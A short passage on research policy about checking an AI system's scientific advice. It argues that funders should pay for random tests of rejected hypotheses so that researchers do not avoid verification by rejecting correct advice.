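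If only accepted advice needs a check, researchers can avoid the work by rejecting the advice. That could lead them to reject more correct advice, particularly about unusual hypotheses that are hard to document. A funder could counter this by also paying for random tests of rejected hypotheses and asking laboratories to publish the results. An individual laboratory has little reason to pay for these tests, because much of what they reveal about an AI's mistaken rejections would benefit other users of the same system.
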